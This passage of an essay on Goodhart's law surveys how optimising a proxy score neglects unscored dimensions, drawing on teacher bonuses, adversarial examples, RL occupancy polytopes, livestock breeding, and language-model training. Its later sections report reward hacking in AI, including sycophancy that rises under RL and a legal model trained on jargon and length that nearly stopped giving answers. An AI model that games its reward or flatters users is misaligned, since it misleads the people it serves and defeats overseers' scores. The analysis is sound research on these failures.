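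The likely reason is that the teachers had effort to spare. An earlier study of Indian primary schools had found that on any given day a quarter of teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching. The bonuses didn't improve attendance, but teachers who were present worked harder and more effectively. Muralidharan and Sundararaman add that good teaching and exam preparation may not differ much in India, and that taking tests can improve students' grasp of untested material.

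The trial shows that rewarding some dimensions can improve others while the shared resource still has slack. This doesn't refute Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which describes what happens once the score can't go any higher. A 3 per cent bonus doesn't push the score close to that limit.

### AI agents with many tools

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' model to AI agents. They argue that *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score without doing what people wanted, is a structural result of limited evaluation and not a bug that engineers can fix. They start from four axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny:

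- The quality of a piece of work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a fixed amount of resources to divide among the dimensions.

In Wang and Huang's model, the agent partly shares people's goals. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how much the evaluation, rather than those goals, drives the agent's behaviour. If a dimension has weight w for people and weight r in the evaluation, the agent acts as if its weight were λr + (1 − λ)w. For a dimension outside the evaluation, r is 0, so this weight is only (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that the agent then puts less effort into the unevaluated dimensions than would be best.

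Suppose quality has two equally important dimensions, and the evaluation covers only one of them but weights it correctly. Quality on each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. With λ = 0.5, the ignored dimension gets 20 per cent of the effort instead of half, and the work keeps 95 per cent of its best possible value. With λ = 0.9, the ignored dimension gets 1 per cent of the effort, and the work keeps 77 per cent of that value. As λ approaches 1, the share of value kept falls to 71 per cent, the same as in the recommender example, because the two models become identical. An agent halfway to sharing people's goals (λ = 0.5) therefore avoids most of the loss.

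The *distortion index* of a dimension is the weight the agent gives it divided by the weight people give it. Wang and Huang propose calculating it before deployment to predict which dimensions an agent will exaggerate. For example, an evaluation that overweights user satisfaction relative to accuracy should lead to flattery.

They state that, if effort produces quality in the same way on every dimension, a scored dimension gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1. This is wrong, because dimensions compete for effort. Take three equally important dimensions with indices of 3, 1.5 and 0.5, and let quality again be the square root of effort. The second dimension has an index above 1, yet it gets only 20 per cent of the effort, when a third would be best. The conclusion about unevaluated dimensions still holds, because they always have the lowest index. But they all share the same index,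 1 − λ, so the index can't show which will be most neglected.

A fifth axiom concerns tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, since the agent can use it well or badly. Wang and Huang assume that a fixed fraction of the possible pairs of tools each add another dimension, because the agent has to combine the two tools correctly. The number of dimensions then grows with the square of the number of tools. If the resources for evaluation grow more slowly, the share of dimensions they cover falls towards zero.

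Suppose each tool and each pair of tools adds a dimension, and evaluators can cover two dimensions per tool. With 10 tools, they cover 20 of 55 dimensions (36 per cent), but with 100 tools they cover only 200 of 5,050 (4 per cent).

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain tools. Their proof relies on harm rising as coverage falls, but they don't establish this, and it depends on how much the uncovered dimensions matter. The evaluation of the 100-tool agent covers 4 per cent of its 5,050 dimensions. Under the square-root rule, with λ close to 1 and correct weights for the covered dimensions, the work keeps about 20 per cent of its best possible value if all dimensions matter equally. If each uncovered dimension matters only a hundredth as much as a covered one, the work keeps 99.9 per cent.

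They also reject judging an agent's whole performance with a single overall score, arguing that one number provides only one dimension of feedback. But one number can depend on every dimension, and maximising a score that equalled true value would cause no distortion. The difficulty is getting the weights roughly right, as in the restaurant example.

Wang and Huang suggest a direct test, which is to give the same model more and more tools and measure the quality of its work on dimensions the evaluation leaves out.

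### When qualities support one another

The four axioms alone don't imply that dimensions compete. For that, Wang and Huang also assume that the quality of each dimension depends only on the effort spent on it. But careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They acknowledge this and say that such links weaken the distortion without removing it.

That is correct for mild links. In the example with two equally important dimensions, suppose each unit of the scored quality also produces half a unit of the ignored one. An agent that optimizes only the score then achieves 83 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 71 per cent without the link.

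A stronger link can stop an ignored dimension from going to its minimum. Suppose a taxi firm has 100 hours a week to divide between driving and maintenance, and its score is the distance driven. Badly maintained cars break down, so the distance is proportional to

(driving hours)^0.8 × (maintenance hours)^0.2

The firm then maximises its score with 80 hours of driving and 20 of maintenance, although the score doesn't include the condition of the cars. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem doesn't apply, because cutting maintenance below 20 hours no longer lets the firm drive further. The firm may still do too little maintenance. If passengers' safety makes 30 hours the best choice, the firm does 10 hours too few, which is a much smaller failure than doing none.

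The protection lasts only as long as maintenance affects the score. If the firm judges its managers on a single week and neglected cars take a month to break down, a manager maximises the score by spending all 100 hours on driving. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn of the same problem when workers paid by the piece use shared equipment.

Dimensions can compete even when they don't share a budget of money or time. If a factory can produce more only by burning more coal, clean air competes with output even when the factory has unlimited funds. The first theorem depends on whether giving up some of an ignored dimension always allows more of a scored one, which has to be checked separately for each dimension.

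## How close ordinary options lie to the score's errors

A search can also go wrong by selecting options that look ordinary on every dimension, unlike a diet with 500 gallons of vinegar, which is easy to recognise as strange. When options have many dimensions, even if the score misjudges very few of them, almost all the others can be a short distance from a misjudged one. A search that can choose its direction may therefore reach a misjudged option with only a small change.

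### The neighbourhood theorem

Suppose options have d independent dimensions, each following a standard bell curve, and the score seriously overrates some of the options. Call the set of overrated options E, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard bell-curve value is below t. If E has probability Φ(−a), then the options within distance r of E have a probability of at least

Φ(r − a)

This is the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, which Sudakov and Tsirelson published in 1974 and Borell in 1975. The table shows the result for a = 6, where E contains about one option in a billion.

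| Distance from E | Minimum share of options within that distance |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 98% |
| 10 | 99.997% |

Whether 8 is a long way depends on the number of dimensions, d, even though d doesn't appear in the formula. Two random options are typically √(2d) apart, which is 14 in 100 dimensions and 141 in 10,000. Spreading a move of length 8 equally over 10,000 coordinates changes each by only 0.08 standard deviations, or about half a centimetre for the height of adult men.

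When options follow a bell curve, no set of a given probability has fewer options near it than a *half-space*, which contains every option where some weighted sum w is above a limit. If w follows a standard bell curve and the limit is 6, the options within distance 8 of the half-space are those where w is above −2, which is 98 per cent of all options. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compare this to fencing off a field of a given area, where a circle needs the least fence.

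Random sampling does not show how close E is. A billion random draws would include about one member of E, typically about 141 away from any given option. The nearest member is much closer, but sampling would almost never produce it.

### Errors without an extreme coordinate

The move can be spread thinly only if E has a suitable shape. If the overrated options are those where x₁ is above 6, then every one of them is extreme on the first dimension, and anyone who checks that dimension will notice. Suppose instead that the score overrates options where

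w = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀₀₀) / 100

is above 6. An option with w = 0 then enters E if each coordinate rises by slightly more than 0.06. On average, this adds only half a far-out value to the 27 that a random option has anyway. The option's distance from the average rises from 100 to 100.18, well within the thin shell where nearly all options lie.

The option is still six standard deviations from the mean on w, so an inspector who knew that w mattered could catch it. But every option is extreme on the weighted sum that uses its own coordinates as weights, so the inspector would have to know in advance which sums to check.

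Limits on individual dimensions, like Dantzig's caps on bouillon cubes and bran, give little protection here. Yudkowsky's edge instantiation predicts a winner that people would find weird, but this option could be mistaken for a typical plan from the firm's engineers. The result doesn't depend on heavy tails, since w and all the coordinates are normally distributed.

The change in w depends far more on the direction of a move than on its distance. A move of length 8 in a random direction typically changes w by about 0.08, while a move of the same length straight towards E changes it by 8.

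An option that the score misjudges is not necessarily bad. If true value hardly changes over a short move, the new option is about as good as the old one, and the search has raised the score without improving anything. However, the theorem holds for any set, including the set of options that score highly but are disastrous. If one option in a billion belongs to that set, nearly every option is within a distance of 8 of a disastrous one. True value can change that much over a short move when many small harms add up, as with the factory's 1,000 chimneys.

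### Adversarial examples

Researchers have studied errors that lie close to ordinary inputs mostly in image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misjudges it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks make these errors because they behave too much like weighted sums, not because they are too irregular, as people at first suspected.

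Suppose a model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds up the results. If every input changes by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε·m·n. With 10,000 inputs, weights of 0.01 and a change of 0.08, it rises by 8. As n grows, the same change to each input raises the total by more.

A neural network's *gradient* shows which way to change each input to increase the network's error. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every input by the same small amount in that direction, in a single step. In one photograph, changing each pixel value by 0.007, the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, changed the network's answer. A simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary images and 99 per cent of images altered this way, with each pixel moved by a quarter of its range.

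Networks trained on images with random noise as large as the adversarial changes still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples cut the error rate on them from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

The linear explanation assumes that a neural network is linear in the region around an input, which isn't literally true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found many separate linear pieces between the input and the adversarial image. A network can still behave roughly like a weighted sum on a larger scale, and Ford and colleagues found evidence that it does.

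Researchers added random Gaussian noise to images. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes a linear model misclassify 1 per cent of the noisy copies of an image, the nearest image it misclassifies is 0.23 away from the original. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the noisy copies are about 5.5 away. For most of the images tested, the nearest error that a targeted search found was about as far away as it would be for a linear model with the same error rate on noisy copies.

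The neighbourhood theorem applies exactly to the noisy copies, however real photographs are distributed, because Ford and colleagues chose noise that follows a bell curve. If a network misclassifies 1 per cent of the noisy copies, half of all the copies must be within 0.23 of an error. For the five networks they examined, the measured distances were close to this limit.

### The inevitability results of 2018

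In 2018 several groups used this kind of geometry to prove that nearby errors are unavoidable under certain conditions. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a steered search along the inner sphere found errors. These were 0.18 from the search's starting points on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

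"Adversarial Spheres" proves that the average distance from a point on a unit sphere in d dimensions to the nearest error is at most roughly a/√d, where a is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution's upper tail equals the error rate. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of one in 10 million therefore puts the average distance at no more than about 0.23. In versions of the paper's experiment with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

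A simpler network, better suited to the task, learned to classify every possible point correctly after training on 50 million examples, so no point had an error nearby. But when Gilmer and colleagues started the same network from a perfect solution and trained it on only a million examples, errors appeared within 1,000 steps, even though its average performance on the training objective was improving.

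The appendix to "Adversarial Spheres" describes a classifier that adds up the squares of only 760 of a point's 2,000 coordinates and compares the total with a threshold. Ordinary points on the outer sphere have totals above the threshold, so the classifier gets fewer than one point in a billion wrong. Yet a typical outer point crosses the threshold if its 760 scored coordinates shrink by 14 per cent and the 1,240 ignored ones grow by 8 per cent. This moves the point by about 0.13, whereas two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.8 apart. The error comes from the ignored dimensions, even though none of them becomes extreme.

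Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. They measured the distance to the edge of a class instead of to an error, so their result applies even to perfect classifiers. The guarantee weakens as the images in a class become concentrated in a smaller part of the space.

They also showed that the number of coordinates can be misleading. Replacing each pixel of an image with a block of identical pixels adds dimensions, but it doesn't make the best possible classifier any easier to fool relative to the size of the image. Similarly, in the bell-curve example, if the 10,000 coordinates are really 100 independent features recorded 100 times each, the guaranteed distance to E rises from 8 to 80, and a move spread evenly across them changes each coordinate by 0.8 instead of 0.08. As with the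 shared budget for shifts, the result depends on how many separate ways the options vary.

In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs was much easier to fool than one for enlarged images of handwritten digits, though both kinds of image had just over 3,000 dimensions. The researchers attributed the difference to the greater variety of the photographs. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

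The most general result is from Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), who proved in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that nearby errors exist wherever the options show concentration of measure and the classifier's error rate is not too small. This covers any list of n independent features if distance is the number of features that change. If errors have probability p, the share of options that need more than t changes to become errors is at most e^(−t²/n)/p. With 10,000 features and an error rate of one in a billion, changing at most 500 features can turn all but at most 1.4 per cent of options into errors.

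This version holds for features with heavy or light tails, not just bell curves, as long as the features are independent. But it limits only how many features change, so their new values may be extreme.

### What measurements of real images show

Researchers have tried to measure how concentrated real images are, since these don't follow bell curves with equal spread in every direction. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for a set that contains about 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and has as few other images near it as possible. They counted an image as near if changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 could move it into the set. If even the best set had nearly all the images near it, every classifier that gets about 5 per cent of images wrong would be easy to fool.

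The best set found in earlier work had only about 18 per cent of images in or near it. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) reduced this to 6.3 per cent by searching among half-spaces. So a classifier that errs on 5 per cent of images could in principle resist small changes on 93.7 per cent. Existing classifiers did far worse, and Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not an important cause of their vulnerability. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) likewise takes these measurements to show that concentration explains only a small part of that vulnerability, and argues that a full account must also consider how people label the images.

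Part of the explanation is that real data vary much more in some directions than in others. Prescott and colleagues generalised the neighbourhood theorem to bell curves with unequal spread, where the largest standard deviation becomes the unit of ordinary distance. If options vary ten times as much in one direction as in the rest, E can lie six of these larger units from the centre in that direction. The theorem then guarantees only that 98 per cent of options are within 80 of E, instead of 8. Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap for handwritten digits. They constructed a set containing 1 per cent of the images that lay 6.59 away from an image on average, while the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7 per cent error rate were only 1.3 away.

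These measurements are evidence against geometry as the main explanation, but the worry remains because the networks' errors were close to ordinary images, closer than any theorem requires. Better training could in principle move the errors further away, which is encouraging, but Prescott and colleagues did not show that any learning method can find a classifier with more distant errors.

More recent work supports this view. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated the share of the space that each class of images occupies. That share shrank at least exponentially as resolution increased, so quickly that the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues no longer guaranteed anything. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the geometry as a warning, but one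 that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Yet Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that higher resolution makes networks easier to fool. They trained networks on the same images at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 and measured the change needed to fool each network on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. For one network trained to resist attacks on pictures of vegetable seeds, the typical change per pixel fell from 2.6 to 0.5 per cent of the brightness range as resolution rose. For another, which removed noise from its input first, it fell from 0.8 to 0.4 per cent. Forcing a network to give a particular wrong answer took only slightly more change than forcing any wrong answer. This matters for optimisation because a search for high scores needs errors that raise the score.

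Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is how the data and the geometry interact or how the networks are designed. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) derives adversarial examples for untrained image networks with random weights, which suggests that design has some role.

### Whether a search finds the error

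An error can be close to every option and still be hard to find. Suppose a score overrates a plan only if 30 particular dimensions are above or below average in one secret pattern. A random plan has a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of matching, or about one in a billion. A typical plan has 15 of the 30 dimensions on the wrong side, and shifting those 15 to the other side moves the plan only about 3.9. But the score doesn't change until all 30 match, so partial matches can't guide the search. It has to try combinations more or less blindly, and it will need hundreds of millions of attempts.

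If the score is a smooth function like w, the search can follow the gradient and reach an error in a few steps. Neural networks are usually closer to this case, because developers train them by following gradients. Gilmer and colleagues point out that finding the nearest error is computationally intractable in general, but the search only has to find one that is close. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an algorithm can find nearby errors in time that grows only as a power of the number of dimensions, provided the errors are not too rare.

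Steering saves search effort, but it doesn't make the result more probable under the base distribution. If a method always lands in a set that has a one-in-a-billion probability under that distribution, its divergence from the distribution is at least 20.7 nats. That is about twice the level at which performance typically began to fall in OpenAI's early experiments. A limit on divergence can therefore keep a steered search out of such a set most of the time, even when the set lies close to ordinary options.

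The search must also be able to adjust the dimensions independently. A program can do this with the pixels of an image, but a factory can't change its staffing, noise and electricity use one at a time, so the combination of small changes that leads to an error may be impossible to achieve.

### Goodhart's curse and adversarial examples

*Goodhart's curse* is Yudkowsky's name for the tendency of powerful optimisation to select options that a proxy overrates. He had not worked out exactly when it applies, though it does little harm when the proxy and true value are correlated bell curves. Sören Mindermann, in a comment signed Sören Mind (2017), suggested that it arises under mostly the same conditions as adversarial examples.

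People often care about high-level features of the world, such as whether someone is happy, and a neural network may estimate these features from a detailed description. An AI system can then adjust the details until the estimate is high. Attackers fool image classifiers in this way. The method requires an input with many dimensions, so it can't arise in a model that has only two correlated bell curves.

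Mindermann distinguishes this from picking the best of many data points based on noisy measurements, which selects for the noise even when there is nothing to adjust. Picking the best of n points without noise is more like evolution, which improves the input by selection. Adversarial attacks usually follow the gradient instead.

Gilmer and colleagues' sphere results fit the suggestion, since the steered search found errors only in 100 or more dimensions. But a proxy can also fail in few dimensions, as the bakery's burnt loaf shows. That failure requires a visibly extreme crust, six standard deviations darker than usual. With 10,000 dimensions, a change of the same overall size can be too small to notice in any single dimension.

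## What has been observed in simulations, animal breeding and language models

The mathematics gives conditions under which an ignored dimension moves, but we need observation to learn how often real scores meet them. The most useful evidence comes from small simulated worlds, farm animals bred for yield, and language models trained on narrow scores.

### Policies as points in a polytope

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied simulated worlds small enough for a computer to find the best policy exactly. An agent in such a world moves between *states*, such as the squares of a grid, by choosing *actions*, and collects a reward at each step.

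They describe each policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

The sum runs over all steps t, and γ is a number below 1, such as 0.9. We find a policy's total reward by multiplying each frequency by the reward for that state and action, then adding the results. Total reward is therefore linear in the occupancy measure, however complicated the policy is.

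An agent can act in a state only as often as it reaches that state, so the frequencies must satisfy one linear equation for each state. They also can't be negative. The possible occupancy measures therefore fill a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides, and finding the best policy is a linear program. Some corner of the polytope has the highest reward, by the corner theorem. Each corner belongs to a *deterministic* policy, which always takes the same action in a given state.

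These corners also contain many zeros. With 512 states and four actions in each, a policy has 2,048 frequencies, and at least 1,536 of them are zero at a corner. This is also true of a corner that maximises true reward, so the zeros alone are not a sign of harm.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Suppose a warehouse robot has one state and can pack quickly, pack carefully or wait. Each step of quick packing yields 1 parcel, and each step of careful packing yields 0.8. Quick packing also breaks goods worth 0.5 parcels per step, so its true value is 0.5. The score counts parcels and ignores breakages. With γ = 0.9, the discounted frequencies of the three actions always add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the polytope is a triangle with one corner for each action.

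Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow roughly the steepest path towards a higher score. The table shows that path for a robot that starts by choosing at random.

| Stage | Quick | Careful | Waiting | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Waiting reaches zero | 5.6 | 4.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| Highest score | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5.0 |

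At first the robot replaces waiting with both kinds of packing, which raises the score and true value. Once it reaches an edge of the triangle, it can raise the score only by replacing careful packing with quick packing, so true value falls and breakages end at their maximum.

A small change in the score can also switch the robot from one extreme policy to another. If the score included more than 40 per cent of the cost of breakages, the highest-scoring policy would be to pack carefully every time. Just below 40 per cent, it would be to pack quickly every time, and true value would drop from 8 to 5.

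To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated grids, grids with a cliff, trees and random networks of states. For each one they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in ten proportions to make proxies of varying quality. They then optimised each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, true reward rose and then fell. In most of the others it kept rising.

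The falls were usually small. In another set of random worlds, the average fall, including cases with no fall, was about 2 to 3 per cent of the gap between the worst and best policies. All rewards came from limited ranges, so heavy-tailed errors in the reward can't explain the falls.

The number of states in a world had no significant effect on the size of the fall, and the fall was very slightly smaller in worlds with more actions. The angle between the proxy and the true reward mattered more and had a correlation of 0.29 with the size of the fall. This is evidence against the idea that having many dimensions is itself the problem.

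The figure of 19.3 per cent is harder to draw conclusions from because the proxies were random mixtures, whereas people choose a proxy they think is connected to their goal. The proxies also had wrong weights on many dimensions, rather than correct weights on a few and none on the rest.

### Stopping early

The best place for the robot to stop is where this path first reaches the edge of the triangle. Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule that works without knowing the true reward, given an upper limit θ on the angle between it and the proxy. The agent stops when the gain in score per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain in the steepest direction. Beyond that point, continuing would lower at least one possible true reward within angle θ of the proxy.

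The angle θ for the robot is about 33 degrees, so sin θ is 0.54. Along the edge of the triangle, the score rises only 19 per cent as fast as before, so the robot stops there with a true value of 6.3. But the rule is pessimistic. If quick packing broke nothing, stopping at the edge would lose 0.9 of a possible 10.

In the simulations, the rule prevented every fall but lost 10 to 44 per cent of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world. An agent that ignored the rule would usually have done better, so Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. The rule also fails if the true angle is larger than assumed.

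Later work starts from a policy that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) measures the correlation r between proxy and true reward under this base policy, then limits how far training can move the occupancy measure away from it. The distance is the χ² divergence, which is the average factor by which the new policy multiplies the frequency of the things it does, minus 1. If both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

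true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

If a single decision has bell-curve scores and r = 0.9, choosing the best of 10 candidates has a χ² divergence of 4.3 and raises the proxy by 1.5, which guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.7. Choosing the best of 100 has a divergence of 49 and raises the proxy by 2.5, but the lower bound on the change in true reward falls to −0.6. True reward may well still rise, but the correlation no longer guarantees it.

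*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops this approach by training a policy for the worst case among the possible true rewards. Realistic worlds have too many states to list, so the method trains a second network to estimate the ratio between the new policy's occupancy measure and the old policy's.

### Selection over many generations

Breeders score animals on a few traits and let the best ones reproduce. The *multivariate breeder's equation* predicts how the average of every trait then changes in the next generation:

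Δz = G · β

Δz lists the changes in the averages. The *selection gradient* β lists how strongly selection acts on each trait directly, with a zero for every trait that selection ignores. G is the genetic covariance matrix, which records how much each trait varies genetically and how closely each pair of traits varies together. If farmers select dairy cows for milk alone, the equation reduces to

change in milk = G₁₁ · β₁

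change in fertility = G₂₁ · β₁

where G₁₁ is the genetic variance of milk yield and G₂₁ its genetic covariance with fertility. Fertility moves in proportion to this covariance, much as an ignored dimension does under best-of-n selection.

Breeders, however, select again in every generation. Suppose milk and fertility have a genetic correlation of −0.3, and selection raises milk by half a genetic standard deviation per generation. Fertility then falls by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, which farmers might not notice. After 20 generations, milk is up by 10 standard deviations and fertility is down by 3, if G stays the same, though in real herds it changes over time. No single round of selection in the original population could realistically have found a cow that far above average in milk. Each generation reshuffles the genes of the selected parents, giving breeders new candidates.

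### Milk, meat and litters

Milk production per cow has more than doubled in forty years, according to *Protection of Dairy Cattle in the EU*. The average in the EU is 6,900 litres a year, mainly as a result of genetic selection, and the highest-yielding cows give 10,000 or more. The European Food Safety Authority concluded that long-term selection for yield is the major cause of poor health and welfare in dairy cows. It has this effect because, for long periods, the highest-yielding cows put more energy into milk than they get from their feed.

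This shortage also coincides with the start of pregnancy. *Research in Reproduction* describes it as an evident cause of infertility in high-yielding cows, though other factors may contribute, and reports that about 60 per cent of pregnancy attempts fail. This figure doesn't show how much selection has reduced fertility, because there is no failure rate from an unselected herd to compare it with, and dairy farming has also become more intensive. Selection for milk could hardly reduce fertility to zero, because a cow has to calve before she gives milk. A high score therefore requires some fertility even though the score ignores it, as it required some maintenance in the taxi firm example.

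Chicken experiments provide cleaner evidence because researchers can keep selected and unselected lines side by side. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* describes an experiment in which broilers (chickens raised for meat) selected for fast growth had weaker antibody responses than birds from a lighter line and from a randomly bred line, which serves as the base distribution. In another experiment, a fast-growing line was more susceptible to Marek's disease than a slow-growing one. A meta-analysis of poultry studies found that selection for faster growth had a large negative effect on immune function.

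A 1998 review by Rauw and colleagues found that livestock selected for high production efficiency appear to be at greater risk of behavioural, physiological and immunological problems. The review's explanation is that selection directs the animal's resources towards the selected traits and may leave too little for traits outside the breeding goal, which is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

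Pig breeding is a milder example of the problem Yudkowsky illustrates with smiley faces. Breeders selected sows for large litters but did not score the piglets' size or health. According to *Research in Reproduction*, more of the piglets were runts or had health problems before birth.

van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, describe a similar pattern across livestock. Past breeding goals centred on growth and neglected fertility, health and welfare, and farmers now cull animals early because of infertility, lameness and udder infections. They also point to a different kind of link. Selection for growth went along with inbreeding, which led to genetic defects in cattle, sheep and pigs. The defects need not have any genetic covariance with growth, because inbreeding can make any harmful recessive gene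 more likely to show its effects.

Some breeding programmes have avoided these effects. *Reproductive robustness differs between generalist and specialist maternal rabbit lines* reports that North American Holsteins produce milk at the expense of fertility, but cites studies of dairy cows and rabbits in which high production did not cause such harm. Some breeds sustain production, fertility and health together in different environments. Unscored dimensions can also improve. *Livestock and climate change* reports that faster growth and better use of feed in broilers have substantially reduced greenhouse gas emissions per unit of weight. It adds that the same kind of selection may harm health and welfare unless breeders measure and control the effects, and that highly productive animals reach their potential only with plenty of feed and other resources.

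### Putting fertility into the score

Breeders can also use the breeder's equation to calculate how much protecting an ignored trait would slow improvement in the trait they select for. With a genetic correlation of −0.3 between milk and fertility, they can keep fertility constant by giving it 0.3 times the weight of milk. If they know each animal's genetic merit exactly and select as strongly as before, milk then improves √(1 − 0.3²) times as fast, or about 5 per cent more slowly. After 20 generations, milk is up by 9.5 standard deviations instead of 10. With a correlation of −0.9, keeping fertility constant would slow the improvement in milk by 56 per cent.

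*Research in Reproduction* recommends such a weighted programme for several traits, together with better methods of producing embryos and detecting when cows are fertile. But it reports that dairy fertility had improved little over the preceding decade, despite much research. Including a trait in the score helps only if breeders can measure it well and give it enough weight.

### The same equation for language models

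Darwin wrote in 1869 that someone who keeps selecting for one peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) quotes this remark and shows that reinforcement learning follows George Price's 1970 equation from evolutionary biology.

Let s measure how strongly a model's output shows some trait, such as flattery. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the output's probability. The average level of the trait then changes by

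Cov(ω, s)

which is the covariance of ω and s across the outputs the model produced before the step. Suppose 20 per cent of outputs flatter the user, and a training step multiplies their probability by 1.2 on average, perhaps because they tend to be longer and the reward favours length. Flattery rises to 24 per cent, even though it is not in the reward.

The derivation takes two lines. After the step, the average of s is the old average of ω·s. Since ω averages 1, subtracting the old average of s leaves the covariance. The result is exact for any distribution, with heavy or light tails. It also covers best-of-n selection, where ω is the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹. (A second term appears if the trait is something inside the model, because its measurement can change as the model changes.)

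Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave some answers a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If none of the answers had the trait, it could not appear, however long training continued.

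They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a supposed user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of correct hints varied between runs, from 10 to 90 per cent. Copying hints is clearly coupled to the reward. For a model that solves 40 per cent of the questions, copying raises the reward if the hints are right 75 per cent of the time and lowers it if they are right 10 per cent of the time.

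To measure sycophancy, Soubki and colleagues gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and checked how far changing the hint moved its answers. The covariances, added up over 100 training steps, closely matched the measured change. But the equation needs the new probabilities as an input, so it can account for a change only after training has made it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common.

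### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to sound like a lawyer. The score rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. They then tested the model on 320 yes-or-no legal questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
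| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Questions answered in the required form | 90% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50% | 7.2% |
| Correct answers, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

During training the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a "true reward", worth 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, which stayed close to zero even though the model became nearly useless. The test results imply an average of about 0.10 before training, because right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out, and about 0.03 afterwards, because the model rarely answered.

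The likely link is a limit on response length. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens, the word fragments in which language models write, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end. The score rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. Average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, which left little or no room for the answer. The added text used tokens needed for the answer, just as a gain on one dimension leaves less for the others under a fixed budget.

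Sahoo and Shenk note that the model may also have learned to avoid committing itself, which a test with a higher limit would reveal. They trained one model once, and the accuracy of 65.7 per cent is based on about 35 answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether legal ability changed. But the damage began after little optimisation. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy had already fallen to 33 per cent by step 45 of 476.

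One suggested fix is to ask for the answer first and reward length only up to what fits within the limit. This would remove the competition without changing what the score measures. Adding correctness to the score would also help, but a small weight might not be enough. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while a typical response late in training scored about 1.0, so correctness would need a weight of more than 2 for a short correct answer to score as well as a long evasive one.

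### A penalty on what the model wrote

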